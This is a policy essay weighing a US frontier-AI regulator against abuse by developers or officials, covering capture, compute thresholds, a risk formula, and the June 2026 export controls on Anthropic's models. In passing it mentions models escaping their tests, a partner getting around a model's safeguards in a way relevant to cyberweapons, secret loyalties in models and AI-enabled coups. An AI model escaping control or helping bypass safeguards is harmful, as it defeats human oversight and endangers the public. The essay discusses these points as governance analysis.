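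The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, shows that capture can do serious harm and that a partly captured regulator can still be useful. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane only after China and the European Union had, but it then kept it grounded for 20 months. No American official could do that to an AI model. American airlines also went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash. The FAA can't take all the credit, because airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, but few passengers would choose to fly without it.

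### Political misuse

A president may be able to use a regulator against his critics without having it issue any orders. In September 2025, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The commission licenses television stations. Within hours, a large station owner that needed its approval for a merger dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel returned in less than a week, but Carr had issued no order for a court to review.

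An AI regulator could also use delay to punish critics. If it approved a friendly company's models in 10 days and a critic's in 60, the critic would lose 50 days on each model in a very close race. The regulator would have an innocent explanation for every delay. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that some officials would be willing to do this.

Favouritism could do even more damage. If a regulator approves a dangerous model as a favour to a friend, hospitals and banks may trust it more than they would have trusted an untested one.

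Amodei's June plan makes punishment harder by requiring a third-party test before officials can block a model. An official who wanted to stop a harmless model would have to get a bad result from the testers or explain why he was ignoring a good one. The agency's discretion to lengthen the waiting period is more worrying. If it could set a different period for each company, it could punish one by making it wait longer. A single period for the whole industry would be much safer, because lengthening it would also hurt companies the president favors.

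Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to block models without making contested judgement calls, though he would still give them that power. He prefers to slow development by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can count chips more objectively than they can judge danger, so a cap applied equally to every company would leave less room for favouritism.

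### Tests that the staff can't finish

OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI a deadline to finish testing a model, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses it. Khan concludes that the testing requirement is binding only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

Suppose five developers each finish six models a year, the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI has the staff for two tests a month. CAISI can then test at most 24 of the 30 models a year. If all five developers finish a model in the same month, three go on sale untested. A developer that expected its model to fail could wait for a busy month.

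Congress could instead forbid any release until the testers finish. A shortage of staff would then delay harmless models too, and whoever sets the order of the queue could favour some companies over others. The best remedy is probably to hire enough testers, which should be affordable with so few companies to cover. Khan suggests that at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

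Money can't immediately solve the shortage of methods, however. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. Simpler terms also take time to define. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring reports of serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

### The fight over 10^25

A regulator can also cover the wrong companies. Anthropic's draft applies to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the same threshold as Europe's. David Sacks objected in October that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill covered only true frontier companies. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks said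 that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

But Anthropic's June framework covers a developer above the threshold only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Rijo reports that the draft also has a $500 million revenue test. A startup with $20 million in revenue and ordinary research costs would be exempt no matter how large its model was. Sacks is still right that more companies will meet both conditions as the industry grows.

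Raising the threshold to 10^27 would create a different problem, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 10^26 in two years and slightly more than 10^25 in four. Almost at once, the higher threshold would miss models that could hack as well as today's best. Combining a low threshold with a size test seems better, but it would miss a laboratory that spent $900 million a year on research and had no products.

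Congress could let the regulator adjust the thresholds. Khan warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. She would require the regulator to consult the public and justify each change, as American agencies normally must when they revise binding rules.

### Regulation as a race

Amodei used to think it was too early for binding rules. He argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important risks. As evidence, he writes that when his own company, Anthropic, gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. That is a good reason to wait until officials know more.

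In *Regulating AI*, the political economist Steven Callander (2025) treats regulation as a race between policymakers learning what to regulate and an industry gaining the political power to stop them. Society learns about many of the harms only by using the technology, so the industry has to grow for the learning to happen. As it grows, it acquires employees who vote, money for campaigns and customers who like its products. Officials may therefore be unable to pass a rule by the time they know which one they want.

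An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of designing a good rule today, 60% in a year and 75% in two years. Its chance of passing a rule over the industry's objections is 80% today, 50% in a year and 20% in two years. The chance of ending up with a good rule then falls from 32% today to 30% in a year and 15% in two years, even though Congress gets better at designing one.

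Congress could also create an agency now and let it write the rule in two years. This would have a 60% chance of working (80% times 75%) if the agency remained independent. If the industry had a 50% chance of capturing it in the meantime, the chance would fall to 30%, slightly worse than regulating at once. Callander favours an independent agency and thinks a new one dedicated to AI is less likely to be captured than an existing one. But an agency's legal independence may not last. In 2025, Trump fired members of several agencies despite laws meant to protect them from removal, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out while their cases continued.

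Callander's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how quickly the AI industry is gaining power. The events of 2026 fit it only partly. Developers became much richer, but the industry also became easier to regulate in some ways, because models escaped from their tests and many of the companies' employees asked for regulation. It would be risky to count on similar embarrassments happening again.

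### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

Some opponents compare AI with nuclear energy. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, while the world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. On this view, regulation restricted a useful civilian technology while leaving governments free to build weapons. With fewer reactors, Americans also burned more coal, and the pollution killed people. An AI law that restrained companies but exempted the military could similarly leave the most powerful models with military and intelligence agencies.

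History doesn't show that restricting nuclear reactors led to more weapons. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, eight years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened. High costs and weak demand for electricity, as well as regulation, held back reactors. Controls on nuclear materials may even have kept weapons from spreading. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though alliances also helped limit the spread.

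The comparison makes a strong case against a military exemption. Armies buy AI models from the same companies as everybody else, so a limit on training would restrain both military and civilian uses unless Congress exempted one of them. Amodei also wants separate limits on the government, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He proposes entitling anyone facing adverse government action to AI as capable as the government's, which could help a small developer fight an unfair order.

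Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million. Fewer companies might then reach the frontier, and those that did would have more power. Callander adds that the first companies in an industry can lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which pushes newcomers to copy them.

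The size test answers much of this, since the smallest companies would pay nothing. Khan still describes the audits and evaluations as a tollbooth for a startup entering the frontier tier. The leaked draft does support a charge of capture, but mostly of another kind. Anthropic used its influence to ask for a regulator that would find it hard to stop Anthropic. (The Pentagon had just spent months trying to punish the company, so this was understandable.)

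Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting both and saying that obeying the regulator shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Having both seems right, since lawsuits alone can't deal with a catastrophe.

A federal law is most likely to increase the danger by cancelling state laws too early. Khan warns that if Congress preempts those laws before CAISI has working tests, the country could spend years with neither. The leaked draft would also have prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.

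By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a federal floor, and that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The first American regulator able to order a shutdown may therefore be a state one.

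### Safeguards Congress could write into the law

The law can give a regulator a narrow purpose by listing the dangers that justify an order and forbidding orders for any other reason. The best evidence that this works is that the only Pentagon label Anthropic defeated was the one with the narrow definition. But narrow wording can stop officials from acting on real dangers. The leaked draft requires an "imminent" risk, so a company could argue that a model able to help terrorists build a weapon over two years doesn't qualify.

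Written reasons probably prevent careless abuses better than careful ones. In 2019, the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason, protecting minority voters, appeared contrived. The administration dropped the question. But officials can learn to write better reasons. Courts blocked Trump's first two travel bans, but in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a third that rested on a formal review of other countries' vetting.

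Court review can work, but it isn't reliably fast enough for AI. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin acted within weeks, but the appeals court took months to rule. The leaked draft spares developers this delay by requiring a court order before the government can stop a model, but that leaves the public exposed while the judge decides. The judge would also have to resolve the scientific questions "without deference" to officials or evaluators. Hashim reports Calvin's objection that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it alone.

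A short suspension that lapses unless a judge extends it would be better. Federal judges already issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days. Nobody has tested whether judges can assess the danger of a frontier model in that time.

An expiry date lets a law end without a repeal. Congress let the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, expire in 1999 after both parties had come to dislike it. But an expiry date is a much weaker check if the person who holds the power can renew it. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An AI law should therefore require a vote of Congress to renew the regulator's powers, though if Callander is right, the industry would be stronger at each vote and might end a regulator that was working well.

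One safeguard is to keep the regulator separate from defence and intelligence agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. It assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger. Congress split the commission in 1974, and in 1990 Congress apologised to those people and offered them compensation. This history is good evidence against combining the jobs, but weaker evidence that separating them produces a good regulator.

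Separation also has a drawback, because the government's best knowledge of cyberattacks and biological weapons is often classified. Khan expects clearances and rules about sharing secrets to be a serious obstacle even within the government. A civilian regulator could ask the National Security Agency to run particular tests and still make the decisions itself.

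## Putting the risks of concentrated control on one scale

Even if Congress wrote all of these safeguards into law, officials might still misuse the regulator's powers. A company with no outside checks might behave well for years. Choosing between a regulator and unchecked companies means comparing very different dangers, such as a president who blocks a critic's model and a chief executive who keeps a powerful model for himself.

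*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to powerful AI is automatically safe. Anyone who expects concentrated power to end in catastrophe has to explain how that power would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Fears about widespread access need the same kind of support.

### Five criteria for every holder

A holder is less dangerous if several independent parties must agree before it can act. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that democracies prevent coups largely through legitimacy, professional norms and scattered veto points. These all depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate. Loyal AI agents could remove that need, so the post recommends requiring several parties to authorise important actions.

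The parties have to be really independent, though. Suppose two officials must approve an order, and each wrongly approves one bad order in ten. If their errors are independent, one bad order in a hundred gets through, but if both rely on the same flawed test, it could be one in ten, the same as with a single official.

It also matters whether the people affected can contest a decision or leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) finds concentrated power most problematic when people can't understand a decision, have it reviewed, negotiate or change providers. The existence of another product isn't enough, since a hospital that has built its records system around one model might need a year to switch.

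A mistake does less damage if somebody can reverse it. An official who wrongly blocks a model can allow its sale a month later, while a company that wrongly publishes a model's weights can't get them back. This favours giving officials the power to decide, but only up to a point, because a long suspension can bankrupt a developer, and that can't be reversed either.

Holders of power also differ in the force they command. The sociologist Michael Mann divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. A holder can convert one kind into another, but *Extreme power concentration* notes that the four kinds are surprisingly independent: a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expect states to regain their dominance in physical force during a crisis, so a comparison made in calm conditions probably understates how dangerous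 a government could be.

The last criterion is how long control would last. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers a majority of people, and entrenches itself so that nobody can contest or reverse the result. They note that leaders have usually lost power eventually, because they died, their values went out of fashion or their allies turned on them. AI systems that kept carrying out a leader's wishes could stop any of these from ending the leader's control.

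| Holder | Who else must agree? | Can people contest or leave? | Can a decision be reversed? | Force | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer's chief executive | Usually nobody outside the company | Customers can leave; others can mostly only sue afterwards | Yes for a closed model, no for published weights | No army, but possibly a powerful hacking tool | Until rivals catch up, if they can |
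| US president using older powers | Often nobody at first | Courts can intervene, sometimes after months | Often, but not every lost contract or copied model | Police, prosecutors and armed forces | Until the next president, if elections stay fair |
| Chinese government | Nobody outside the Communist Party | Hardly | Only if the Party agrees | Police and armed forces | No fixed limit |
| User of an open-weight model | Nobody | No | Nobody can recall the copy | Whatever the model makes possible | As long as the model is useful |
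| Proposed regulator with a 30-day stop authority | A judge, for anything longer | Developers can go to court | Usually, but not the lost time | Court orders, which the state enforces | 30 days an order |

No holder is best on every measure. A president commands far more force than a chief executive, but also faces elections and courts. The regulator looks good partly because its row describes a law that nobody has passed, while the other rows describe existing holders. A fair comparison would use the regulator Congress is likely to create, with the staff that regulator is likely to hire.

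### Two published comparisons

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, put the same six questions to six ways of governing AI or similar technologies. The questions ask:

- whether decisions rest on public reasons that the people they bind could accept;
- whether an independent body can get information, demand explanations and impose consequences;
- whether outsiders can correct or halt the system;
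- whether the people affected can challenge decisions;
- whether the right level of government has the authority;
- whether the arrangement would survive the failure of one part.

Rost rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The companies' voluntary safety commitments did worst, failing on four questions and strained on the other two. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but can't compel anyone to cooperate, was strained or failing on four. The EU's AI Act was strained on three. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices was strained on only one, because staff cuts of about 15% had raised doubts about its capacity. Its oversight was strong on correction because the agency can recall a device and has used that power.

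This is decent evidence that a regulator with real legal powers can be better designed than self-regulation, but weaker evidence about why. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and have the weakest rules, so Rost can't tell which of the two explains the difference. Rost made all the ratings alone and considers three of them borderline. The study dates from April 2026, before the European AI Office could enforce its rules on frontier models.

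The ratings have a bigger gap for anyone worried about political misuse. To judge whether people could challenge the FDA, Rost looked at patients and doctors, who can refuse to follow an AI device's recommendation. But a vindictive official would go after the manufacturers. A regulator also scores higher on correction if it can halt a product, although that is the power its opponents fear. Rost didn't rate a government that uses procurement law against a critic, and left out China because assessing it fairly would require reading its regulations in Chinese.

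In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks whether AI developers or the organisations that use their models, such as banks and hospitals, should have the final say. Suppose a law firm's AI agent is about to send a client's documents to an outside expert. The developer can train the model to be careful, but only the firm knows whether the client agreed.

Wang rated the organisation using the model as strong on five of six criteria: bearing the consequences, knowing the context, working across different AI systems, keeping a usable record, and avoiding further concentration of power. Wang rated the developer as strong only on the sixth, seeing dangerous capabilities early, where the organisation was moderate.

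The result depends heavily on the choice of criteria. If weak counts as one point, moderate as two and strong as three, the organisation scores 17 and the developer 10.5. The developer scores higher only if seeing danger early counts more than 7.5 times as much as each of the other criteria. That weight would be absurd for the law firm's documents, but it might be reasonable for a model that can design pathogens. Wang agrees that the two decisions differ, and would leave the release of dangerous capabilities to developers or other "upstream" authorities.

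Wang acknowledges being close to one of the systems for recording AI actions that the paper favours. The comparison also leaves out regulators and foreign governments, so it can't settle who should control a release. But one of its criteria applies well to that question. Wang thinks whoever has authority should bear the consequences, and a frontier developer bears only a small part of the damage if its model helps criminals attack a hospital. The developer's customers don't bear most of it either, since the patients may never have bought anything from an AI company.

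### Adding private and public abuse together

Neither comparison adds up the risks, but an older economics paper shows how one might do it. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) divides the dangers to people and their property into "disorder" and "dictatorship". Disorder is harm by private parties, such as theft, monopoly pricing and bribing a judge. Dictatorship is harm by the state and its officials, including regulators who help a company keep out its competitors.

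Djankov and colleagues measure disorder and dictatorship as losses compared with a world in which property is perfectly secure. This ideal is only the zero point of the scale, and no real option reaches it. A society can rely on market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation or state ownership. Each gives officials more power than the one before, which generally reduces disorder but increases dictatorship. The best choice is the one with the smallest total loss from the two.

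In an invented example, disorder does 10 units of harm under market discipline, 6 with lawsuits, 3 with regulation and 2 with state ownership. Dictatorship does 0, 1, 3 and 8. The totals are 10, 7, 6 and 10, so regulation is best. In a country whose officials do twice as much harm, the totals become 10, 8, 9 and 18, and lawsuits are best. Whether a given regulator is a good idea can therefore depend on the country.

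Djankov and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the United States created so many regulators between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and other large firms had become rich enough to overwhelm injured workers and customers in court by hiring better lawyers or bribing judges. Regulation also led to more capture, because a more powerful state is more worth capturing, but they think the country still ended up better off. In their view, the case for regulation is strongest when the two sides have very unequal resources, as a frontier developer and a hospital patient do.

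### A formula for a single power

The same approach works for one AI safety power. The formula below is an original illustration, not a published result, and all of its numbers are invented. It covers the chance of serious abuse over some fixed period, such as ten years:

- *p* is the risk of abuse by developers if lawmakers withhold the power.
- *s* is the risk of abuse by the government through its older powers.
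- *e* is the share of *p* that the new power would prevent.
- *k* is the factor by which the new power changes *s*. It is below 1 if officials use the older powers less, and above 1 if the new power helps them use the older ones.
- *a* is the risk that officials repurpose the new power.
- *d* is the added risk from foreign rivals if the power slows American developers.

If lawmakers withhold the power, the total risk is *p* + *s*. If they grant it, the total is (1 − *e*)*p* + *ks* + *a* + *d*. Granting is therefore better when

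*e·p* + (1 − *k*)*·s* > *a* + *d*.

The left side is the abuse that the new power prevents, and the right side is the abuse that it adds.

Suppose *p* is 4% and *s* is 3%. The new power would prevent a quarter of the abuse by developers (*e* = 0.25) and a tenth of the abuse through older powers (*k* = 0.9). It has a 1% chance of being used for some new abuse (*a* = 1%) and doesn't help foreign rivals (*d* = 0). Granting the power would then prevent 1.3 percentage points of risk and add 1, which is slightly better than denying it. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

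| Case | Developers | Older powers | New power | Foreign rivals | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power withheld | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0 | 0 | 7.0% |
| Power granted | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0 | 6.7% |
| Granted, but *e* = 0.1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0 | 7.3% |
| Granted, but *d* = 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Granted, but *k* = 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 7.0% |

A regulator makes things worse if it misses most abuses inside companies (*e* at 0.1) or reduces the United States' lead over China too much. If officials go on using their older powers exactly as before, the two choices come out equal.

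Someone who argues only that officials would misuse the power is counting *a* but treating *p* and *s* as zero, as if nobody could abuse control over AI today. The left side of the formula is then zero whatever the regulator achieves, so even a one-in-a-million chance of misuse is enough to justify withholding the power. This is an example of what Demsetz called the nirvana approach. A supporter who sets *a* and *d* to zero makes the opposite mistake and will favour every power that does any good.

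*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) avoids that mistake. It proposes a new body to watch for risks building up across the frontier AI industry, and lists the harms that body could cause. Established companies might capture the body, the state might abuse its reporting powers, and development might move to countries with weaker rules. The paper also lists the burden on small developers, which the formula omits because a burden isn't an abuse of power.

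The formula omits accidents too, although preventing them is one of the main reasons to create AI safety powers. If the new power also cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 5% to 4%, granting it would be better in every row of the table. Delays to useful medicines and other products would count against granting the power.

Lawmakers can also choose a weaker power, such as a disclosure requirement. Suppose it would prevent 15% of the abuse by developers, leave the use of older powers unchanged and carry only a 0.1% risk of repurposing. The total risk would be 6.5%, lower than the 6.7% for the stronger power. Comparing the stronger power only with doing nothing would miss this.

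### Where the formula breaks down

#### Harms of unequal size

So far the formula has included only the probability of abuse, not how bad it would be. Suppose abuse by a developer would last two years and abuse by the government ten. If we multiply each risk in the original example by the duration of the abuse, the new power prevents 5 units of harm (1 × 2 plus 0.3 × 10) and adds 10, so lawmakers should withhold it. If abuse by a developer would instead last ten years and abuse by the government two, the same probabilities mean that the power prevents 10.6 units and adds 2, so lawmakers should grant it.

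Permanent control is even harder to put on this scale. A 1% chance of ten years of abuse and a 0.01% chance of a thousand years both amount to 0.1 expected years of abuse. Nobody can tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.02% risk, but the difference would double the expected harm.

#### Risks that overlap

Adding *p* and *s* assumes that developers and governments abuse their power separately. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people planning a coup would target the company or agency that decides who can use the best models. They might threaten its leaders, win them over or plant their own people inside it. If a president's allies took over a developer from inside, that plot would count towards both *p* and *s*. If one percentage point of each were the same plot, the total risk today would be 6%, not 7%. Plotters who found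 the developer too well guarded might then try the regulator, so some of the risk that the new power removed from *p* would reappear in *a*.

AI failures can happen together without anyone planning them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at once, and cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through the developers' programming interfaces. One faulty model could therefore disrupt many companies on the same day.

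Suppose each of three hospitals in a city has a 2% chance of losing its AI system on any given day. If the failures are independent, all three lose their systems on the same day about once in 340 years. If the hospitals use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, this happens about seven days a year. Each hospital's own risk is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, the city can't send patients to a hospital with a working system.

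Safeguards have the same weakness. If a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator all use the same test for secret loyalties in a model, they provide only one check, because a loyalty that the test misses gets past all three. Someone who estimated *e* by assuming three independent checks would greatly overrate the new power. Requiring the regulator to design some of its own tests would help, even if those tests were no better than the developer's.

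#### Capture

A captured regulator overlooks abuses by the companies it favours and may also punish their rivals, so *e* falls and *a* rises at the same time. In the original example, lowering *e* to 0.1 raises the total from 6.7% to 7.3%, and raising *a* to 1.5% raises it to 7.2%. Doing both raises it to 7.8%. Testing one change at a time therefore underestimates the damage from capture. Giving the regulator more power may also increase the chance of capture, as Djankov and colleagues found with American regulators.

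#### Guesses that look like measurements

Nobody has counted enough abuses of frontier AI to say that *p* is 4%. Suppose *p* could be anything from 2% to 8%, *e* from 0.1 to 0.4 and *a* from 0.5% to 2%. With the other numbers unchanged, granting the power could raise the total risk by 1.5 percentage points or lower it by three, so reporting the result as "6.7% against 7.0%" would be very misleading.

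Surveys don't solve this. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to prioritize AI risks, including the concentration of power. Such surveys are useful for deciding what to investigate, but the experts haven't seen many AI-enabled seizures of power either, so their agreement doesn't measure how likely one is.

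Market share can be measured, but it is a poor guide to who could seize power with a frontier model. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration at every layer of the AI supply chain on one index and finds more of it further upstream, among the suppliers of chips and other inputs, than among the companies that make models. It also cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to gain political power. That is a good reason to watch chip makers closely.

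A simulation can make guesses look even more precise. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, models the growth of AI companies' power. Its stated key parameter is how strongly a lead in ability compounds. After ten years, a 10% lead is still 10% if it doesn't compound, but reaches 138% if it grows by 30% a year. So a reader who doubts the 30% has little reason to trust the rest of the forecast, however careful the modelling.

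### When a ranking is sounder than a number

A ranking is enough when one option is at least as good as another on every criterion. For example, one official might be able to suspend a model indefinitely, while another's orders lapse after 30 days unless a judge extends them. The second official needs another party's agreement, faces an earlier challenge, can do less lasting damage and can use no more force than the first. The second power is therefore safer to give to a bad official, whether the chance of getting one is 1% or 20%. But it might stop fewer dangerous models, because a judge could wrongly let an order lapse, so lawmakers would still have to consider how much protection they would give up.

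Rankings are also better when the evidence shows only which risk is larger. A licensing scheme for chips is clearly easier to misuse than a disclosure requirement, but nobody can say by how many percentage points. Still, rankings can't be meaningfully added together. Counting Rost's ratings gives a strained score on the right level of government the same weight as one on the power to halt a dangerous system, and few people would agree with that.

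When the criteria conflict, as they do for a president and a chief executive, any ranking depends on a judgement about which criteria matter most. The formula can then show what someone would have to believe to favour granting the power. In the original example, they would have to believe that it prevents more than 17.5% of the abuse by developers. Investigators could estimate this share by studying past incidents inside AI companies and asking how many an inspector with that power would have caught. The estimate would be rough, but it might be good enough to tell 5% from 50%.

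Numbers are more reliable in fields with long records. Aviation regulators can count crashes per million flights before and after a new rule, so even a small difference may be meaningful. Frontier AI lacks a long record, so two guesses that differ by 0.3 percentage points are effectively equal.

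## When the comparison favours withholding a power

Congress votes on bills that give particular officials particular powers, not on whether to regulate AI in general, so someone who distrusts officials can sensibly want to grant one power and withhold another. To decide which, she needs to know who would have the same control if Congress did nothing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop an AI release even though no AI law gave anyone that power.

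### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary testing, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had just given the government an early look at its latest model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On June 12, the company received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

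The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the workaround was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Pete Hegseth, who had expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof he had been right.

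Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because Commerce published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters but had never sent one so broad.

The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls two of the department's claims novel: that it can control a model under export law, and that letting a foreigner use one over the internet is an export. For years the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But export law (reproduced by GovInfo) exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary federal rules on public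 consultation and judicial review, so a challenger mostly has to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

On June 26, Commerce let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. So officials influenced who could use the best models, although Congress had never given them that job.

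Officials seem to use older powers when they lack a newer one, and the June order is much better evidence of this than the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Officials said they wanted to keep a dangerous model away from attackers, which is the purpose of stop authority, and they used an older law to do it. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* called the result the mandatory approval scheme that Trump's order had disclaimed, "applied with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced".

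### Comparing the five powers

#### Requiring disclosure

If nobody can require disclosure, a developer's executives decide what outsiders learn. They can describe an escaped model in a blog post or never mention it. A hostile official who could require disclosure might make excessive requests for documents from a developer that criticises the government, or leak its trade secrets, but the developer could keep training and selling models.

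Khan thinks Congress could set up transparency requirements faster than any other part of OpenAI's blueprint, because California's law and the companies' own reports already provide templates. She notes that the companies would choose what to redact, and suggests that they file a complete version confidentially with a regulator. A leak would then do more damage. Even so, disclosure is well worth requiring, because it gives officials little leverage and gives everyone else the facts they need to challenge the government or the companies.

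#### Testing before release

Without mandatory testing, the developer decides who may examine a model and for how long. Mandatory testing creates a new danger that an official will use the test to find a pretext for restricting the model. In June, an order took away Anthropic's right to sell a model freely, within days of the company showing it to the government. The complaint that led to the order reportedly came from Amazon, not from the government's preview, so withholding the power to test wouldn't have prevented it.

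The comparison also favours granting this power, provided the law limits what other agencies can do with the test results. Without that limit, a developer has a reason to hide a weakness from the testers. If a test runs late, Khan would consider a time-limited extension instead of letting the developer go ahead.

#### Stopping a release

By default, the developer holds the power here, unless the Commerce Department sends another letter. A new authority to order a stop would therefore be safer than the present arrangement if it replaced the letters, but it could be more dangerous if officials could still send them.

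Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Government lawyers could still argue that a ban on foreign users isn't a suspension, so Congress would do better to mention export controls by name.

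The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, leaves the decision with the executive. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a model escaped control or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage without anyone intending it. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also requires a report to Congress on each order and provides for an appeal. An official could exaggerate a loss of control much more easily than invent 10 deaths.

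Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would combine a federal power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for developers, and would override state AI laws. A bill like that needs the most scrutiny because it would remove the states as a default holder of power over frontier AI while creating a federal one.

This power is probably worth granting if it comes with a narrow list of dangers, a short time limit, a judge and a ban on using export law for the same purpose, but probably not without them.

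#### Stopping or delaying training

Developers decide this for themselves, although the June letter gave Commerce some indirect influence. Rozenshtein notes that controls on a model's weights would have shut out Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

The argument for a direct power is that a model can become dangerous before its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect dangerous properties to arise during training, when they are also hardest to recognise. That uncertainty also helps a dishonest official. If he claims that a half-trained model is dangerous, hardly anyone can contradict him, because no customer has used it and few independent experts have seen it.

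An official has less room to invent a danger if a suspension must follow a definite event, such as a model's escape. The comparison is too close to call for a general power to halt training whenever an official is worried, and the chance of helping a foreign rival counts against granting that power.

#### Controlling computing power

Without a licensing office, power over frontier AI falls by default to chip makers and cloud providers, which at least compete with one another. The office would have no competitors, and it could ruin a critic by taking three months over each application, without ever calling a model dangerous.

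Licences would also miss some of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations that California's lawmakers had proposed as a threshold. An official deciding case by case about chips would therefore have a great deal of power over companies and only a rough idea of which models to worry about. This power is best withheld, and the equal cap that Lifland prefers would be much harder to misuse.

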